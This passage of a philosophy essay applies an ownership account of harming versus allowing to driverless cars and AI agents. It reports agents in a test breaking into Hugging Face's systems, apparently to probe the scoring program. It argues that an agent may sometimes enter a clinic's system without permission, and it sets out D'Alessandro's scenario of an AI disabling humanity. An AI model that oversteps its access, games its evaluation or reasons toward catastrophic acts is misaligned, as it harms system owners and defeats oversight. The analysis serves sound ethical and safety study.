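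Another difficulty is that a state should value all its citizens equally, even though a person may put her own life before the lives of strangers. Perhaps its regulators should therefore forbid cars that favour their passengers. Woollard's point about passengers suggests a partial answer. If a car must not carry its passenger into the boulder's path because that would harm her, a regulator can forbid the manoeuvre without favouring her over anyone, because the same rule would protect every passenger and pedestrian from being harmed for someone else's sake.

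### How far to trust the cases

Woollard's argument that the constraint covers driverless cars relies heavily on a verdict about an invented accident, and some philosophers distrust such verdicts. Joshua Greene found that people typically condemn pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop a trolley, yet most accept dropping him onto the track through a switch-operated trapdoor. It is hard to see a moral difference between the two. If irrelevant details influence our judgments about trolleys, they may also influence those about cars. On this view, designers should begin with general principles, for example that people who travel by car should not shift the risks onto cyclists and pedestrians.

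Lawlor (2022) defends a more limited use of trolley cases. He compares them to laboratory experiments and uses them to explain why we judge two similar cases differently. For instance, someone who thinks we should divert a trolley but a driverless car should not swerve has to find a difference that justifies both judgments. Woollard agrees with Keeling that the cases can help engineers and philosophers identify what matters, even if no car ever encounters one.

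The sceptics' objection threatens some parts of her account more than others. The claim that your body is not really yours if others may use it whenever that would be best is a general principle, and it gives some support to protecting the pedestrian whatever we feel about Hospital Driverless Car. But the claim that a driverless car is more like a driver than like lightning depends much more on the verdict in that case.

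### Blame for robots that do nothing

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots in these dilemmas, based on two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed robots more than humans for failing to do so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, but blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

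In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz tried to reproduce this pattern and tested whether a robot's appearance affects it. In their story, a train without brakes is carrying four miners toward a wall. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant learned that the agent either had or had not switched the train, and rated how much blame it deserved. Pictures showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid.

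The 633 participants in the first experiment blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing and the human more for acting, but only when the story used neutral wording. The difference disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner". The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce this pattern, and people blamed both the mechanical robot and the human more for acting. In the third, with 423 participants, the agent could save the four by dropping a heavy cart in front of the train.

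| Average blame | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral wording, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third experiment, picture of a mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The third experiment gives only weak support. With pictures, a difference between human and robot at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Malle and Scheutz give 3.1% for the text-only version, but they appear to have counted differences in one direction only, and the usual two-sided calculation gives about 6%. In the first and third experiments, people blamed the humanoid robot and the AI in much the same way as the human. Many participants also refused to treat a machine as a target of blame, including 35.5% of those who judged one in the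 first experiment.

Other studies suggest that the type of dilemma matters. In a 2014 study, Scheutz and Malle used a dilemma in which the agent deliberately uses one person as a means of saving four. People judged the sacrifice more harshly than inaction, whether the agent was a robot or a human. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz report three studies of a national-security dilemma. Participants seemed to apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans, but to assign them different amounts of blame.

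These results are less relevant to ownership than they may appear. Neither the repairman nor the robot would lose anything by switching the train, so the story does not test a permission to protect one's own body or property. Switching also kills somebody, so people who blame a robot for doing nothing may think either that it has less excuse for allowing deaths or that the constraint on killing is weaker for robots. Woollard's account fits the first explanation much better than the second.

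### Changing only the owner

The mining story does not mention who owns the robot. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied the roles of a user and a developer but not who owned the AI. In their story, an AI makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants' average blame ratings out of 100 were 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method, the ratings were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI. Adding a developer who had neglected safety testing reduced the blame for the user but hardly changed it for the AI.

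A test of the ownership account could use Victor's boulder and a driverless car that might stop it. One group of participants would read that the car belongs to a private individual, and another that it belongs to a robotaxi company. Within each group, the car would be either empty or carrying a passenger who would be badly hurt. The damage to the car would cost its owner the same share of their wealth in every version, so that participants did not favour one owner for being poorer. To compare harming with allowing harm, a further set of stories would have the car start the boulder rolling by driving on. Participants would say what the car should do, and then separately rate how much the car, its owner, its passenger and its manufacturer were to blame.

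If people reason as Woollard does, then whoever owns the car, they should usually want it to save Victor if it is empty, but not if it has an unwilling passenger. In every version, they should also object to starting the boulder. If they excused a private owner but not a company for keeping an empty car out of danger, that would suggest they give property more weight when it serves one person's own life. Each version would need many more participants than the 30 or so in Malle and Scheutz's second experiment, since the effects they were looking for were small.

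## Access, incidents and developers' rules for AI agents in use

An AI agent usually uses some equipment that its principals don't own. When the shopkeeper's agent files her taxes, for example, it uses the tax office's computers. If ownership matters in the way Woollard thinks, the shopkeeper's permission can't settle whether her agent may use them. In 2026 American courts considered such a dispute, in which customers wanted an AI agent to shop for them and the shop's owner objected.

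### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can find and order goods on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

Before the release and again afterwards, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

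In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the Assistant, although she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". So in her view the customer's permission was not enough. According to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, an appeals court similarly held in 2016 that a website's owner may shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their login details.

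The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the panel that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and that word covers people and companies. The court regarded the Assistant as a tool, so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The user's computer contacts Amazon and exchanges screenshots and instructions with Perplexity's servers, which never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

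Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity is responsible for what it does. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without Apple having visited the store. The judges found no precedent that fitted an AI agent well. They resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favour because courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly and because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

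So the court decided who enters the store, but not whether a customer's permission can override the owner's refusal. Smith also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for the Assistant's actions, and whether Perplexity would count as entering the store if it controlled the Assistant more closely. He added that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

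Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then turned to contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and told customers that an unauthorised agent's access broke the conditions of use they had agreed to. It also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and accused the company of misleading the appeals court.

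At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). This fits the August ruling, since a company whose employees enter the store themselves cannot easily claim that a customer did it. On 1 December, the judge narrowed the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

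### What belonged to whom

Amazon relied on its ownership of the store and the servers behind it. It also cited the many hours its employees had spent building tools to keep Comet out, and the goodwill it might lose if the Assistant chose a poor price or delivery method. A spokeswoman whom Constantin quotes compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

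Perplexity based its argument on the shopper's ownership of her computer and the pages Amazon has already sent to it. Its spokesman defended "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

In Woollard's framework, a shopper's Amazon account resembles a rented car, in that she has a say over how it is used, but only within the owner's terms. If those terms exclude AI agents and she sends one anyway, she uses Amazon's servers in a way Amazon hasn't agreed to, so her permission alone can't authorise the agent. But she could have requested much the same pages herself, so the intrusion is about as slight as the vibrations a person's speech causes in other people's eardrums. It would take very little to justify it morally, whatever a court decides about the contract.

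Amazon has a weaker claim to its customers' attention. Perplexity said Amazon objects to AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, and Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Amazon may lose money if shoppers stop looking at the ads and recommendations. But shoppers' eyes and time are their own, so on the ownership account they are only withdrawing something Amazon was never entitled to.

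The August ruling also resembles the convention that Woollard proposed for driverless cars, under which society would decide whom to attribute a machine's behaviour to. The ruling attributes the Assistant's behaviour to the user under two computer-access laws, but another court could still attribute the same behaviour to Perplexity in a tort case. If the shopkeeper's agent corrupted Ana's record, for instance, the ruling wouldn't determine whether the shopkeeper or the developer had injured her.

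### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The Amazon dispute is about who may use a store that is open to the public, and how. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into closed systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

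OpenAI could authorise its agents to use its own models, processors and test environment, but it had no authority over Hugging Face's systems and so could not have authorised the intrusion. Hugging Face's staff had to detect the attack, contain it and work out what the agents had done.

An intrusion can be a causal imposition without injuring anybody. Suppose a stranger takes your car for a drive while you are asleep, then returns it washed and with a full tank. You are slightly better off, but he has still infringed your right to possess the car. Likewise, when an agent runs commands on someone else's server, a chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the owner's property, even if the owner loses no data.

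Property has weaker protection than a body, so a good enough reason could justify entering someone's computer. The agents at Hugging Face had no such reason. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

People also deliberately use agents to break into systems. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used it with an OpenAI model to compromise several Mexican government bodies. The operators chose the victims, so the intrusions are clearly their doing. But the models ran on servers that the operators did not own. If Woollard's reasoning about guns extends to software, a developer that discovers such an attack has to stop supplying the model and the processor time, even at a serious loss.

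This duty is of little use if the developer doesn't know about the attack. Hugging Face could see what the agents were doing but not whose they were, while OpenAI separately noticed that something was wrong with its test. As Chocron and colleagues point out, nobody attributed the attack to OpenAI until the two investigations connected.

They propose a way to make that connection sooner. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, would put distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. It would then ask the company hosting the model to search its logs from a short period for that code. An operator could write software to strip out such codes, so against those operators the authority would use features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, page layout and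 style. Removing them would also spoil the agent's work. The method can't trace agents whose operators run the model entirely on their own machines.

### Entering the clinic's system

The agents at Hugging Face had no good reason to be there, but an agent might sometimes have one. In *Enter*, the clinic is about to give Ana a dangerous dose because of a mistake in its records. The shopkeeper's agent has found the mistake, but nobody at the clinic answers its messages and the shopkeeper is asleep. The agent could get into the clinic's system without permission and correct the record.

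In Warn, the agent only had to spend the shopkeeper's money and miss her deadline. In Enter, it would also causally impose on the clinic, and the shopkeeper can't authorise that. But the clinic's claim is weak, because a small intrusion on property can be justified when someone's life is at stake and because the clinic's own record endangers Ana. Similarly, if Bob's parked car starts rolling towards Victor, a passer-by may break the window to pull the handbrake, and Bob couldn't reasonably complain.

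The passer-by can see the car moving, but the agent has to infer that the dose is wrong. Ana's doctor may have chosen an unusual dose deliberately. If so, the agent would endanger a patient who was safe by changing the dose. The case would then change from Enter to Overwrite, because the agent would be doing harm even though it meant to help.

Suppose agents find 1,000 apparent mistakes of this kind and are right about 95% of them. If they change every record, they protect 950 patients and endanger 50. Before anyone knows which group Ana is in, her chance of getting the wrong dose falls from 95% to 5%, so she seems to have little reason to object. If the agents are right only 40% of the time, and they may not know this, they protect 400 patients and endanger 600. When a wrong correction is as dangerous as a missed one, entering helps only if the agents are right more than half the time.

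Sending a message avoids much of this risk, because someone who knows why the doctor chose the dose can check it before it is changed. Even if the agent entered the system, it could flag the record for review instead of changing the dose, which would intrude less on the clinic and leave the decision with the people responsible for Ana.

I think the ownership account permits entry in the rare case where the agent has strong evidence and no other way to reach anyone in time. A developer could still reasonably train its agents never to enter a system without permission, because agents make mistakes about emergencies. That reason is separate from the clinic's ownership of its computers.

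### Rules written into a model

A developer can write rules of this kind into a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a model. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model first answers a request, often a harmful one. A model then uses the constitution to criticise and revise the answer, and the developer trains a model on the revised version.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* contains four such constitutions, written for an experiment. One is the deontological constitution, with its permission to pursue personal ends. The others differ from it in what they forbid and why:

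| Constitution | Causing harm | The agent's own ends | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Forbids intentional harm to innocent people; treats causing harm as weightier than allowing it | Permitted within the constraints | Each person is inviolable |
| Consequentialist | Depends on the results | Permitted when they lead to better results overall | Everyone's welfare counts |
| Virtuous | Refuse harmful requests | The AI's own rational flourishing is its ultimate good | Good judgement and character |
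| Subordinate | No separate rule against it | None; humans set the goals | Human authority |

The deontological constitution includes something close to self-ownership, declaring each individual's "body, labor, and agency" inviolable without consent. But a separate article grants the permission to pursue personal ends, and that article does not mention anything that belongs to the agent.

None of the four constitutions has a rule about whose money, accounts or processor time the agent may use. An agent trained on the deontological one would have permission to pursue its own projects but no guidance about which resources it may use for them. For example, it would have no rule about whether it could work on them during a day of bookkeeping that a customer had prepaid for.

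The deontological constitution also gives an uncertain answer in cases like Enter. One article forbids an agent to violate a constraint even to prevent worse violations by others, while another allows exceptions in catastrophes. Whether the agent may enter the clinic's system depends on whether doing so violates a constraint, which the constitution doesn't settle because it has no rule about property.

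The subordinate constitution comes closer to how businesses use agents, because the human decides what the agent is for. But having authority over an agent doesn't mean owning what it uses. The shopkeeper may have full authority over her bookkeeping agent and still have no right to let it into the clinic's computers. A rule of obedience to "lawful and reasoned commands" would keep the agent out only if it could tell that her command was unlawful.

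### What the trained models endorsed

The experiment tested whether training on a constitution gives a model the moral outlook that the constitution describes. The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse harmful requests. They then trained a separate version on each constitution, using 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half revised answers to harmful requests. In one of these requests, a user asks whether morning or night is a better time to steal from a shop.

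The safety examples for these four "broad" models covered many kinds of harmful request. The researchers also trained eight "narrow" models, two for each constitution, using safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. If a narrow model also behaved better in other categories, it had learned something more general than how to refuse the requests in its training examples.

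The original model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the test requests. Every constitution reduced this rate considerably, and even the worst narrow model's rate was about 56 percentage points lower. Among the broad models, the virtuous one was the safest and the subordinate one the least safe. The deontological and consequentialist models did not differ significantly.

To test the models' moral outlooks, the researchers asked whether each model would endorse 360 statements, 90 for each outlook. One statement was that the speaker has a duty to follow certain moral rules whatever the consequences. The researchers then gave each model up to four points for how highly it scored on its intended outlook compared with the other three outlooks, and up to four more for how highly it scored on that outlook compared with the other models. The lowest possible total is two.

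| Constitution | Broad model, out of 8 | Narrow models, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

A developer can therefore give a small model a recognisable moral outlook with a few hundred examples, even when those examples concern only harassment or illegal acts. The researchers call their scoring method naive, and the broad subordinate model did not score well partly because it hedged so often. It explicitly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deferring to authority.

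These results reveal little about how the models would treat harming and allowing harm. All four outlooks recommend refusing to help a thief, and the statements test what a model believes, not what it would do when helping requires a sacrifice. A model could endorse the deontological statements and still corrupt Ana's record to meet a deadline. A better test would give each model the bookkeeping task in versions of Warn, Overwrite and Enter, and compare its actions across the three. Because the deontological constitution also permits the pursuit of personal ends, the test should include a version of the model trained without that article. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the model stayed silent in Warn because of the asymmetry or because it had learned to put its own projects first.

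### Why following the rules may not make an AI safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI could still be dangerous even if the training worked perfectly and it followed deontological rules in everything it did. He calls an AI *morally aligned* if plausible moral rules guide its behaviour, and *safe* if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An AI can be either without being the other.

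One of his examples combines the harming–allowing asymmetry with another common principle, that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill showed that together these principles seem to require people to do as little as possible. Their *paralysis argument* runs roughly as follows:

1. Many everyday actions slightly change when other people conceive children, and so change which children are born. Delaying a driver at a junction may be enough.
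2. Whoever helps to cause a person's existence also helps to cause everything that person suffers, and the harm that she and her descendants do.
3. The action also leads to benefits, but these are unlikely to be vastly greater than the harms, so they can't justify it.
4. Someone who does nothing only allows whatever harms occur, and allowing harm is easier to justify.
5. So people should avoid almost every action.

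Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to deontologists, not as advice. D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's answer that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the action doesn't raise anyone's risk of suffering harm. Delaying a driver changes who will be born, but it normally makes nobody's prospects worse. D'Alessandro worries that an AI might follow the standard principles without this refinement. People usually start to doubt their moral theory when they notice that it has a terrible implication, but he thinks developers can't count on an AI to do the same.

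An AI that accepted the paralysis argument might stop working, and its developer would then replace it. D'Alessandro describes a worse possibility. Deontological rules often require each agent to ensure that she herself doesn't do certain things, and an AI might take this to mean that it should minimize its own future violations. Suppose it believes that creating new people wrongs them, and it expects humans to use it, or a later version of it, to help settle the galaxy. It could then prevent many of its own future wrongs by killing or disabling everyone now. By D'Alessandro's figures, it would harm about 10<sup>10</sup> people to prevent the creation of 10<sup>23</sup> or more.

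The ownership account answers both arguments better than a bare rule against causing harm, and it would let an agent go on doing errands such as filing taxes, although these are inferences from Woollard's premises. An errand that changes which child a couple conceives doesn't intrude on the child's body, because the child has no body yet. Much of what later happens to the child depends on coincidences and other people's free choices, and Woollard doesn't count a harm as the agent's doing if it comes about entirely in those ways.

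The ownership account also doesn't permit the AI to attack people now so that it will commit fewer wrongs later. Each living person has authority over his own body, even when violating that authority would reduce the total number of wrongs the AI commits.

But since Woollard's constraint isn't absolute, an AI that greatly overestimated the stakes could still justify terrible acts to itself. The obvious remedy is an absolute prohibition on killing people, but D'Alessandro replies that nearly every action carries some small risk of death, so a ban on all such risks would leave the AI unable to act, much as strict property rights would forbid lighting a fire. If the developer instead forbids only risks above some threshold, the threshold will be arbitrary. The AI would also need a rule for choosing between two forbidden acts, since it is crucial that it prefer causing a thousand deaths to causing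 human extinction.

Developers can't be sure that an AI is morally aligned. According to D'Alessandro, they would need confidence that the rules are correct, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it can't apply them directly. If these four conditions were independent and a developer were 90% sure of each, the developer should be only about 66% sure that all four hold.

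For these reasons, D'Alessandro would put safety before morality when a catastrophe is possible. People can usually reverse a safety measure, unlike extinction. He doesn't claim that safety should always come first, and one wrong dose at a clinic is not the kind of catastrophe he has in mind. But a developer that trains an agent to break into the clinic's system in an emergency gives the same disposition to every copy of the model, including copies with access to hospitals, banks and power stations. The developer has to decide whether every copy should break in whenever it is convinced it has a good enough reason.
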